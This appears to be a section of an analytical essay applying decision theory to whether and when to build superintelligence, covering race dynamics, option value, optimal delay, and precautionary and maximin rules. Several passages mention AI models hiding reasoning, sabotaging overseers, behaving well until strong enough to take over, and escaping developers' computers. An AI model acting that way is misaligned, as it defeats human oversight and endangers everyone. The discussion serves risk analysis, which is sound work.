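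The unilateralist's curse is a reason to expect that somebody will build, but it also means that a developer alone in wanting to build is probably mistaken. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and five developers independently judge it, each with a 90 percent chance of being right. A developer that considers only its own favourable verdict should be 90 percent confident that the system is safe. If it then learns that the other four judged the system dangerous, the odds become 729 to 1 against safety.

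One remedy is to let the group decide. If nobody builds unless at least three of the five developers judge the system safe, the chance of approving a dangerous one falls from 41 percent to 0.9 percent. Requiring all five to agree would be safer, but it would give a single overcautious developer a veto, and safe systems would be blocked 41 percent of the time.

Developers' judgements are not fully independent, since they read the same research and use similar tests. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance that somebody builds would be only 10 percent. But their agreement would then be no stronger evidence than one developer's opinion, and the majority rule would fail as often as a single developer.

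### Beliefs that cause a race

Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes superintelligence would arrive without him. If every leading developer reasons this way, each is right that the others will build anyway, but the race continues only because they all believe it will.

The world of Trust shows how this can happen between states. The table gives one state's expected payoffs in the model of Roussel and colleagues when two states are equally capable, uncertainty is low, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

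| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| This state races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

The state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 20 percent chance that its rival will pause, and otherwise it should race. Two governments that put the chance at 10 percent will therefore both race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. Another two with the same technology and an equal fear of catastrophe will both pause if they put the chance at 30 percent.

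Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. They also argue that the prize may be smaller than people who favour racing think. Those people usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But if one country's racing encourages the other's, a forecast that China will race has to take American policy into account, and an American developer that cites Chinese competition as a reason to accelerate may be helping to create that competition.

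The belief that restraint is infeasible may still be correct. If a rival government thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than losing, it will race even if it is sure that everyone else will stop, and expecting it to hold back would be a mistake. In the table, pausing while the rival races gives the worst result. A small company also cannot change what the Chinese or US government expects, so it has to take those expectations as given.

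The belief that other developers will build anyway can be both accurate and self-fulfilling. The right response depends on whether rivals would continue if they expected others to stop. Conditional offers can help to test this, such as the pause Irving describes, in which a company resumes training if others do not follow. If a rival refuses a pause it could verify, that is much stronger evidence that it prefers to race than if it keeps building without ever having received such an offer. The United States and China are still roughly in the latter situation, since their leaders have discussed superintelligence but have announced no proposal to stop building it.

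## Is it worth waiting to find out which premise fails?

A developer that doesn't know which premise is false may not have to decide yet. It can wait, look for evidence, and build later if the evidence is reassuring. Because a catastrophe caused by building could not be undone, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of building with not building leaves out. But delay also has drawbacks, and some of them are permanent too.

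### The value of keeping the choice open

Economists first analysed this problem for land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied when a society should develop a natural area that it could never restore, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected values of developing and preserving the area. If the decision can wait and more information is coming, that comparison favours development too much because it leaves out the option value, which environmental economists usually call quasi-option value.

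The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that a government could turn into farmland. The government knows what the farmland would be worth, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Suppose it waits one period and finds out. Keeping the forest is then worth a total of 320 if it contains the information and 60 if it doesn't, while converting it is worth 140 either way. A government that waits can choose the better option in each case. One that converts the forest immediately can never get the 320, and one that promises to preserve it forever could end up with only 60.

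The same reasoning applies to a developer that is only just confident enough to build. As before, the benefit is 1 and the loss is 99, so the break-even risk is 1 percent. The developer has 96 percent credence that the risk is 0.1 percent and 4 percent credence that it is 20 percent. The overall risk is therefore 0.896 percent. Building now is worth 1 − 100 × 0.00896, or 0.104, which is more than zero, so it passes the expected-value test.

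Suppose the developer could wait, learn which figure is right, and then choose. If the risk is 0.1 percent, building is worth 0.9. If the risk is 20 percent, building is worth −19, so the developer would refuse and get 0. Ignoring any loss from delay, waiting is worth 0.96 × 0.9, or 0.864, about eight times the 0.104 that building now is worth. The difference of 0.76 is the option value, which comes entirely from avoiding a 4 percent chance of losing 19. So even though building now has a positive expected value, waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than 88 percent of the value of waiting (1 − 0.104/0.864).

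| Credence that the risk is 0.1%, not 20% | Value of building now | Value of waiting and learning | Share of the value that delay could destroy before waiting became the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −14.0 | 0.225 | All of it |
| 90% | −1.09 | 0.810 | All of it |
| 96% | 0.104 | 0.864 | 88% |
| 99% | 0.701 | 0.891 | 21% |
| 99.9% | 0.880 | 0.899 | 2% |

At 99.9 percent, there is so little left to learn that even a short delay may not be worthwhile. At 25 percent, the developer already has enough reason not to build now, but the option to wait gives it a reason not to give up the system forever, because the research might support building it.

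An irreversible act can be right even when more information is coming, if acting now brings large enough benefits in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the 1974 result against a critic who had argued that option value could be negative. They reply that the critic had confused option value, which is never negative, with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be. In the AI example, the loss from delay would have to exceed 0.76 to justify acting now.

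### What waiting could reveal

The calculation assumes that the developer learns the truth. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if research cannot resolve the uncertainty. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, gives a slightly broader condition, that waiting can be better only if people expect to be better informed later or expect the act itself to have improved. Improvement can help even without new information. If safety research lowered the high figure from 20 percent to 5 without showing which figure was right, building would be worth 0.704. If the developer neither learns nor improves anything, the option value is zero, and it faces the same choice later with the losses from the delay added.

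Waiting can be worthwhile even if the test is imperfect. In the earlier example, where a dangerous system passes the safety test half the time, waiting for the result is worth 0.864 − 0.04 × 0.5 × 19, or 0.484. If a fifth of safe systems also failed by mistake, waiting would be worth 0.311, still three times the value of building now. But if only one dangerous system in ten failed and every safe one passed, waiting would be worth just 0.180, and a delay that reduced that value by 42 percent would cancel the advantage over building now.

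Research can improve the risk estimate more directly than the other two premises. Researchers can study how often existing models hide their reasoning, whether human overseers catch deliberate sabotage, and whether methods that work on weak models still work on stronger ones. The value of this research depends on the bar, because information is valuable only if it could change the decision. If the loss is 1/34 of the benefit, as in Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies, the developer would build whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 20 percent. If the bar is 1 in 67,000, it would refuse in both cases. Learning which of the two risk estimates is right would change the decision only for a developer whose bar lies between them.

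Doubt about the safety standard may therefore matter more than doubt about the risk. The OECD cites a similar result from a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than correctly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

Deliberation could settle some disagreements about the bar, because they are partly factual. The bars that Bostrom and Jones calculate are much higher if AI would greatly lengthen life, and biologists may learn how likely that is and whether ordinary medicine could do the same. Whether future people count equally is a moral question, and people may be just as divided on it after another ten years of debate. But deliberation could also lead to a worldwide vote in favour of building, which would answer the objection about consent.

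A developer learns very little about restraint just by waiting, and has to test it with a conditional offer such as Irving's. If rivals accept, the developer can also wait without falling behind.

If rivals carry on, one may build during the wait. Suppose building now would prevent this, and that the rival's system would be just as safe in the good case but would carry a 30 percent risk instead of 20 percent in the bad case. If people would benefit equally whoever built it, the rival's system has an expected value of −0.296. Waiting then beats building now as long as the rival has less than about a 66 percent chance of building first. The developer can therefore accept quite a high chance that a rival builds first, but only if waiting reveals which risk figure is right.

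### When expecting to learn more does not favour caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decision-makers who face the same uncertainty but expect to learn different amounts about it before their next decision. He showed that, for some choices but not others, those who expect to learn more should do less that they cannot undo.

If the irreversible choice is all or nothing, the natural view is right that the prospect of learning more can turn a decision to act into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. Acting is worth the same on average however much people learn afterwards, because they can no longer use the knowledge. Keeping the option open is worth at least as much with good information as with poor information.

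When people choose how much to do, expecting better information can lead them to do either more or less now. In one of Epstein's models, a planner decides how much farmland to pave over for highways, and paves less if more information is coming. In another, a person decides how much to spend now, then learns something about the return on savings before deciding how much to invest. Expecting better information is a reason to save more, because money already spent can't be invested when the information arrives. It is also a reason to save less, because someone who will make better decisions later can worry less about the future.

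How a person's saving changes when better information is coming depends on their relative risk aversion, which is the same as Jones's γ. They save more if γ is below 1, the same amount if it is exactly 1, and less if it is above 1, the range Jones considers more sensible.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) later found that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had generally recognised. It still does not favour flexibility when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another, which means a high γ in Epstein's savings problem.

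The decision to create a system that could permanently take control is close to all or nothing, so the prospect of learning more favours waiting. How fast to increase the size of models and how widely to deploy them are matters of degree, and a government that expects rapid progress in safety research might sensibly let companies go further this year than one that expects none. Expecting to know more later is therefore not enough reason to oppose that policy.

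### Learning by waiting or by deploying

Epstein's decision-makers receive their information automatically. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make a similar assumption about AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

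In the paper's numerical example, society starts with a 20 percent credence that there will be a disaster and expects that, if one is coming, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers that credence. By Bayes' rule, it falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Half of the sectors that adopt the technology would be unable to abandon it, and the damage in each would be between one and five times its output. The best policy is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and expand gradually over about 40 years. Private firms would move sooner because they bear only part of the damage.

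Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. When they raise the technology's growth rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The damage from misuse grows along with the technology's capabilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, they find that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

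The absence of a disaster is good news only if the disaster had a chance to appear. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, even if none do. This is plausible for something like disinformation, which researchers can recognise on a small scale, but much less plausible for superintelligence. Ten years without a disaster would be hardly any evidence of what a superintelligence would do if none had been built. Even if one were running, those years would be weak evidence if the system could tell that it was not yet strong enough to take over.

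Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms by using AI. (Gans is not the economist Gan who modelled a pause between the United States and China.) The model has two periods, and the more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to notice any harm before the second. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. With a 30 percent chance of harm, using it everywhere in the first period is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, so a planner who would learn nothing from using it should not adopt it. But if full use reveals whether AI is harmful and the planner can then withdraw it, the second period is worth 0.7 × 1. That brings the total to 0.5, so the planner should adopt AI everywhere in the first period.

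The table gives the best amount of adoption in the first period for these figures, with both periods counting equally.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Use teaches nothing | Use reveals harm, and adoption is reversible | Use reveals harm, but adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When adoption is irreversible, a planner who was ready to adopt AI everywhere keeps it out of a third of its possible uses in case of bad news. A slightly more worried planner, who would not adopt AI if there were nothing to learn from using it, tries it in almost half of its possible uses. A planner more worried than that still refuses. Learning from use can therefore justify an irreversible trial, but only when AI already looks nearly worth adopting.

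Gans mainly considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, after which a regulator can still respond. An AI that killed everyone would also show that it was dangerous, but no one would survive to respond.

Fisher and Hanemann had already described the same division in the debate about land. They ask whether development is the only way to get the information, and how much development it takes. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. But biologists can study what an area is worth undeveloped without developing any of it, and Fisher and Hanemann think this is the more common case. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the argument for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as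 an example.

With AI, the answer probably depends on the system. Companies have learned a lot about misuse and safeguard failures by deploying models that could not cause a catastrophe. But they may not be able to learn how a system behaves when it can escape oversight without building one that can. Gans's argument therefore supports wide use of the weaker models but gives little support to building the dangerous one.

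### What delay costs

The most obvious harm from waiting is the loss of lives that a safe superintelligence might have saved. About 62 million people die every year. In the example with a loss of 99, suppose the whole benefit of success consists of longer lives for people now alive, and 2.5 percent of them die each year, as in Bostrom's model. A ten-year delay would then destroy 22 percent of the benefit, and an 85-year delay would destroy 88 percent. Deaths on this scale are terrible, but they don't outweigh the value of finding out whether the risk is 20 percent, unless extinction is much less bad relative to the benefit of success than the example assumes.

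During a delay, the world remains exposed to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Bostrom adds that AI just short of superintelligence could make the waiting period more dangerous than the present, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. The OECD describes a comparable problem with climate change, where a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it cannot recover but allows irreversible warming.

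A pause may also make the eventual launch more dangerous. If the pause stops training but lets companies keep making chips and improving algorithms, developers will resume with much more computing power and better methods. Capabilities could then jump suddenly, and society would have had no experience with the systems in between. In the worst case, the pause would last until ordinary computers could run a dangerous model, a situation no government could control. The size of this risk depends on the pause's design. Limits on chips and research would reduce it, and slowing development without stopping it might avoid much of it.

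A temporary halt can also become a permanent ban, which destroys the option it was meant to preserve. Bostrom thinks this risk depends on who imposes the halt. If a leading company pauses alone, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. If a government imposes a moratorium after a campaign has made superintelligence seem shameful, the moratorium may last long after the reasons for it have gone. A well-enforced treaty would leave no country where development could continue. The pauses most likely to last long enough for people to learn something are therefore also the most likely to last too long.

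Timing also matters for political reasons. Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and be less willing to stop later, when stopping would do more good. People who warn of a catastrophe could also lose credibility if none follows. Both risks are real, but they apply to almost any precaution against a rare disaster, and it is hard to say how much weight they deserve.

### When to stop waiting

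If safety research keeps lowering the risk of a launch, another year of waiting eventually does more harm than good. Bostrom cites a simple 2021 model by Binder in which the only aim is for humanity to survive. Binder's rule is to stop waiting once the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch is no greater than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

Suppose that other causes carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year and that research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year. When the launch risk is 10 percent, another year lowers it to 9 percent. The chance of success rises from 90 to 91 percent, a proportional gain of 1.1 percent, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. When the launch risk is 1 percent, another year lowers it to 0.9, and the gain of about 0.1 percent is only just as large as the risk of waiting. If r is the yearly background risk and k is the rate at which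 the launch risk declines, the right time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to

p = r / (k + r)

In the example, this threshold is a little under 1 percent. A system that started at 20 percent risk would take about 29 years to reach it. A government that feared a nuclear war and put the background risk at 1 percent a year would launch at about 9 percent. If research made no progress, k would be zero and the formula would permit a launch at any risk short of certain extinction. A constant background risk would eventually end humanity, so almost any gamble would be better than waiting forever. This conclusion assumes that the background risk never falls, but people could lower it in other ways.

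Bostrom asks a different question, which is what delay would give people now alive the longest lives on average. The danger of waiting is then ordinary death, at a rate of 2.5 percent a year without superintelligence (m₀) and 0.07 percent with it (m₁). The launch should come when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

With no safety progress, this gives the 97 percent limit of Bostrom's simplest model. The table shows the limit for faster rates of progress and Bostrom's optimal delays for three starting risks.

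| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Launch once the risk is below | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

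An early launch makes sense when safety research progresses either very slowly or very quickly. When progress is slow, another year of waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, so the acceptable risk is high. When progress is fast, the acceptable risk is low, but research soon lowers the risk to that level. The longest delays come between these extremes, when the starting risk is high and research lowers it slowly but still fast enough to justify waiting.

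If a system's launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 29 years under Binder's rule and eight months under Bostrom's model. The models differ mainly in whose survival they count. Bostrom's also overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but 62 million deaths among 8 billion people is about 0.8 percent. With that lower rate, the risk would have to fall to 6 percent before launch instead of 19, and the delay for a system starting at 50 percent would double to about 20 years. The best death rate to use is probably between the two, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

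Caring less about the distant future also lengthens the delay. A discount rate of 3 percent a year changes Bostrom's recommendation from launching immediately to waiting 29 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, and to never launching if the risk stays at 50 percent. If nobody will ever be able to meet the standard, the choice may therefore be between launching now and never launching, and the better choice in the models depends on how much people value the later centuries of a very long life.

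Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, and much more slowly after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months, and if it started at 20 or 50 percent, the best policy is to launch then. Bostrom therefore recommends developing the capability quickly and pausing before full deployment.

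This advice assumes that developers can safely keep a finished system while they study it. If a model can escape from its developer's own computers, training it is the irreversible step, and researchers can learn the most about it only after that. They would learn less from a pause before training, but they would not need to be able to contain the system.

In a more complicated model, Bostrom supposes that developers do not know the starting risk and run safety tests while they wait. The best plan is then a rule for deciding when to launch based on the test results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, good results allow an earlier launch, so testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent.

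The tests improve expected welfare by less than 4 percent in every scenario, compared with an eightfold increase in the example with a loss of 99. Bostrom attributes the small gain partly to the model's weak and infrequent tests. The model's low value for avoiding extinction must also contribute, since a bad result then seldom rules out a launch permanently, and even a good test is useless to a developer that would launch whatever the result.

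## How should an error that cannot be undone be weighted?

Waiting keeps a choice open, but it can also be a mistake. A developer that waits when it could have built safely gives up part of the benefit, and one that waits while a more careless rival builds may leave everyone in greater danger. The table compares these errors with the error of building a dangerous system. As in the earlier examples, success is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −99, and a world in which nobody builds is worth 0.

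| What is true | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The risk estimate is wrong: the risk is 0.1%, not 20% | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| The bar is wrong: a 25% risk is acceptable, and the risk is 20% | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| No premise fails: the risk is 20% and the bar is 1% | −19 | 0 |
| Restraint is infeasible: a rival builds at a 30% risk unless the developer pre-empts it | −19 | −29 |

A developer that waits learns which row is true and then builds only if building is worthwhile, but the delay reduces the value of building by a fifth.

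With these stakes, building at a risk of p is worth 1 − 100p. At a risk of 0.1 percent, building now is worth 0.9, and building after a delay is worth four fifths of that, or 0.72. In the second row, the risk really is 20 percent, but the bar should have been 25 percent. A break-even risk of 25 percent means that a catastrophe is only three times as bad as success is good, so building now is worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2, or 0.2, and waiting is worth 0.16.

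If no premise fails, building is worth 1 − 20, or −19. A developer that waits learns that no premise fails and never builds, and because everyone else can hold back too, the result is 0. In the bottom row the risk and the bar are the same, but the rival will not hold back. Building first keeps the rival out and is again worth −19. If people benefit as much from a rival's success as from the developer's own, waiting is worth 1 − 30, or −29, because the rival builds instead.

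Cases where several premises fail together fit into the first two rows with little error, as long as the rival's system is also safe when the risk estimate is wrong. Even with a 25 percent bar and a rival that builds at a 30 percent risk, building beats waiting by only 0.4.

### When building now has the higher expected value

Call the credences in the four rows a, b, c and d, from top to bottom. Subtracting one column from the other shows that building has the higher expected value only if

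0.18a + 0.04b + 10d > 19c

Suppose the credences are 50, 20, 15 and 15 percent. The left side is 0.09 + 0.008 + 1.5, or about 1.6, and the right side is 2.85. Waiting is better, even though the developer is 85 percent sure that some premise fails. The two rows in which the system is acceptable have a combined credence of 70 percent but add less than 0.1 to the case for building now, because waiting in those rows only delays building.

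The decision therefore depends mainly on the two bottom rows. Building is the better choice only if infeasible restraint is nearly twice as probable as no premise failing. If the top rows keep their 70 percent, the probability of infeasible restraint has to rise from 15 percent to a little over 19 percent, leaving under 11 percent for the third row. This agrees with the earlier result that pre-empting such a rival lowers the risk only if the chance of restraint holding is below a third.

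To justify building now, a developer that rules out the bottom row must believe the chance that no premise fails is below 1 percent, even if it puts all its remaining credence in the top row.

With the original credences, building is worth −5.21 and waiting −3.96, and almost all of the loss from waiting comes from the rival. A promise never to build would be worth −4.35, since it would give up the benefits in the top rows and do nothing about the rival. So the argument for waiting rather than building now does not support a promise never to build.

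### Deciding without probabilities

If a developer does not trust its credences enough to weight outcomes by them, it can use two well-known rules that need only the entries in the table. Maximin selects the option whose worst case is best. Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where an option's regret in each row is the difference between its value and the best value in that row.

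The worst entry for building is −19 and the worst for waiting is −29, so under maximin the developer builds. Building has a regret of 19 if no premise fails and 0 in the other rows. Waiting has regrets of 0.18, 0.04, 0 and 10. The largest regret is 19 for building and 10 for waiting, so under minimax regret the developer waits.

The rules disagree because maximin does not measure how much better the other option would have been in the same row. Once the −29 determines which worst case is worse, the loss of 19 that waiting would have avoided in the third row does not affect the choice. A developer using maximin therefore acts as if restraint were certain to be infeasible. Minimax regret instead compares the harm from building wrongly with the harm from waiting wrongly.

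The same split can occur in much smaller decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The lake's death is valued at −12 and the chemical's harm to land animals at −5. The worst outcome is −17 if the lake is treated and −12 if it is not, so under maximin it is better to do nothing. But the greatest regret is 5 from treating the lake and 7 from doing nothing, so under minimax regret it is better to treat it.

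Hansson regards maximin as the more cautious rule because taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcomes. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret, partly because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. In the AI table, Hansson's preferred rule leads the developer to build the dangerous system. Few people would call that precaution, but it is consistent with avoiding the worst outcome, since waiting might be both useless and followed by something worse.

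This assumes that building keeps the rival out. If both build, the total risk is 44 percent, as in the earlier example, and building in the bottom row is worth −43 instead of −19. Waiting then has the better worst case as well as the smaller maximum regret, and it has a larger advantage in expected value than before. If building might keep the rival out, the earlier threshold of 58 percent applies in the bottom row.

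Ignoring probabilities also has a drawback. Maximin would give the same answer even if the chance of a rival building AI were one in a million. In the encyclopedia's example, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its minimum is higher, even if the chance of getting only 5 from the second is 1 percent.

### When the worst case should decide

For this reason, defenders of maximin usually restrict it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in a theory of justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, a decision-maker should use the rule only when:

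1. the probabilities are unknown or extremely insecure;
2. the decision-maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner (2004) argues that climate change plausibly meets the core conditions, because some possible outcomes are catastrophic, nobody knows the probability of abrupt change, and the estimated price of stabilising emissions was "only" 2 percent of world production. AI fits the conditions less neatly. The risk estimates are insecure enough, and there are detailed accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, but people who expect AI to cure most diseases care a great deal about what they would give up. Someone who accepts Bostrom's comparison of life expectancies would say that AI plainly fails the second condition, which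 requires caring little about what is given up. Gardiner observes that many attacks on precaution are really disputes about whether such conditions hold, and that seems true here.

The conditions also require that maximin guarantee an acceptable outcome. In the full table it guarantees only −19, so Gardiner's version does not justify the developer in building. If restraint is feasible and the bottom row disappears, waiting guarantees at least 0 and gives up at most 0.18, and maximin favours waiting. Governments that can all stop together may be in that position, but a company whose rivals will carry on is not.

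Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions select easy decisions, in which rules that usually conflict with maximin agree with it. The shortened table supports this. Minimax regret favours waiting by 19 to 0.18, and expected value favours waiting for anyone less than 99 percent sure that building is acceptable. Gardiner's rule therefore adds little where it applies, and it gives no guidance when a rival makes the decision hard. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, using practices from navigation to argue that caution takes diverse forms that nobody can rank as stronger or weaker.

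Greg Bognar, another critic, proposes replacing the restricted rule with ordinary expected utility, treating outcomes as equally probable when nobody knows their probabilities. With 25 percent in each row of the full table, waiting is worth −7.0 and building −9.2. But the answer depends on how finely the developer divides the possibilities, as it does with following the most likely moral view. The developer could split the bottom row, in which restraint is infeasible, into "a rival company builds" and "a rival state builds" and give each of the five rows 20 percent. Infeasible restraint would then be twice as probable as the case in which no premise fails, and building would have the higher expected utility.

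Catriona McKinnon gives a moral reason to concentrate on the worst case. Writing about climate change, she compares "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which people take precautions that turn out to be unneeded, with "Methane Nightmare", in which they take none and the Earth becomes barely habitable. She argues that nobody should impose on later generations conditions that they could not accept for themselves. Her argument is a good reason to treat a wasted delay as a minor error. It fits a permanent loss of human control better than extinction, which would leave no later generations to live under those conditions. It cannot settle what to do about a determined rival, because a catastrophe caused by the rival would fall on the same people.

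### Does precaution forbid every option?

The entries in the table are averages, and −19 is not a possible final outcome of building, which ends either in success, at 1, or in catastrophe, at −99. Waiting can also end at −99, if the rival's system causes the catastrophe. The two options therefore have the same worst final outcome, so maximin applied to final outcomes does not rank one above the other.

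*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes this kind of objection to precaution in general. The precautionary principle appears in many environmental treaties. Its weak versions hold only that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against a serious threat. Strong versions require regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to cause significant harm. Sunstein argues that a strong version is paralysing, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because each of these creates risks of its own.

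Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they consider only some of the dangers. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, focus on risks that come easily to mind, and neglect the wider effects of regulation. Both sides of the AI debate can make this mistake. A campaigner may see only the danger from the system a company wants to build, while the company's executives see only the danger from their rival's. Filling in all four rows partly corrects the mistake, but it does not remove the conflict.

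A common reply is that the precautionary principle covers only severe dangers, and that regulating and not regulating seldom do equal harm. This answers someone who compares the side effects of a safety rule to a nuclear accident, but it fails when both options might end in extinction. Steel points out that requiring a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies does not help either, because the evidence against the precaution may also meet that minimum.

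Other defenders appeal to the difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it. Steel rejects this argument for governments because imposing a regulation is itself an action. The distinction has more force for a single developer, but in the bottom row, a company that relied on it would have to accept a 30 percent risk to everyone instead of 20 percent.

Steel's own answer is proportionality, which combines consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution not also count against it. Among precautions that meet this requirement, efficiency favours the one with the smallest downsides. To find a suitable version, one fixes a safety target and then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence under which the principle is consistent.

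In the AI table, a limit on the chance of catastrophe can pass Steel's test of consistency. With credences of 50, 20, 15 and 15 percent, building now has an overall 10.05 percent chance of catastrophe. Waiting has an 8.55 percent chance, because the developer may still build later and a rival may build in the meantime. A rule against any option with more than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe forbids both. A 9 percent limit forbids building now and permits waiting, so it passes the test.

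Steel's method therefore avoids the charge of incoherence, but the 9 percent limit depends on how dangerous waiting is, not on what risk anyone should find acceptable. Calculating it also required the probabilities that precaution was supposed to do without. The method doesn't always favor waiting, either. If the credence in infeasible restraint were 25 percent and the credence in the third row were 5 percent, the risk from waiting would be 11.55 percent, and a consistent rule could permit building and forbid waiting.

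According to the encyclopedia, Steel also reviewed past decisions about hazards and found that regulators had often delayed too long, with serious and lasting harm. In supposed cases of excessive caution, governments had often imposed no regulation, or only something mild and easily reversed, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Steel attributes the pattern to conflicts between short-term gains for an influential party and harms that are uncertain or distant. AI development involves the same conflict, which is a reason to suspect arguments for going ahead. But halting a whole technology is a far larger step than requiring a label, so the mildness of past precautions is weak evidence of how much harm a halt could do.

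### A range of credences instead of one

A developer who cannot give exact credences might still be willing to give a range. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) develops a rule for this situation. It begins with an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg, in which one urn contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another contains 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Someone who correctly bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn wins $100. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they must bet on. No single probability can explain this, because if the chance of drawing black from the unknown urn is below 50 percent, the chance of drawing red must be above 50 percent.

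Gilboa and Schmeidler suppose that such a person has a set of probabilities, C, and judges each act f by its lowest expected utility within that set:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

If the share of black balls could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, a bet on either colour in the unknown urn is worth $30 at worst, against $50 for the known urn (assuming utility is proportional to money). They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if using this formula. One of the conditions is uncertainty aversion, which means that a person who is indifferent between two bets must like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on in the unknown urn gives an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

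The formula gives ordinary expected utility when C contains a single probability, and maximin when C contains every possible probability. In the AI table, the formula can favour either option, depending on what the developer is unsure about.

Suppose the developer is confident that the top two rows have probabilities of 50 and 20 percent, but thinks the chance of infeasible restraint could be anywhere from 5 to 25 percent, with the third row making up the rest. Building is worth −5.21 across this range, because it is worth −19 in both bottom rows. Waiting is worth −1.06 if the chance of infeasible restraint is 5 percent and −6.86 if it is 25 percent. If the developer compares the options by their minimum values, it builds, because −5.21 is better than −6.86. Building is like the known urn because its value does not depend on whether rivals would have held back.

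Now suppose that the credence that restraint is infeasible is fixed at 15 percent and the credence that the bar is wrong at 20 percent, but the chance that the risk estimate is wrong could be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent. Building and waiting both have their lowest values at the pessimistic end of that range, −8.20 for building and −4.07 for waiting, so the developer waits.

Ambiguity about how dangerous a system is therefore favours waiting, while ambiguity about rivals can favour building. A developer that cites uncertainty as a reason for caution should say which kind it means. In both examples, the midpoint of the range is the original set of credences, under which waiting was better.

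*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this dislike of unknown probabilities from risk avoidance, which means giving extra attention to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. With the original credences, a risk-avoiding developer has reason to wait, because waiting has an 8.55 percent chance of catastrophe rather than 10.05 percent. So the two attitudes may lead to opposite advice, although people with either one would describe themselves as preparing for the worst.

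### The two errors in a treaty against superintelligence

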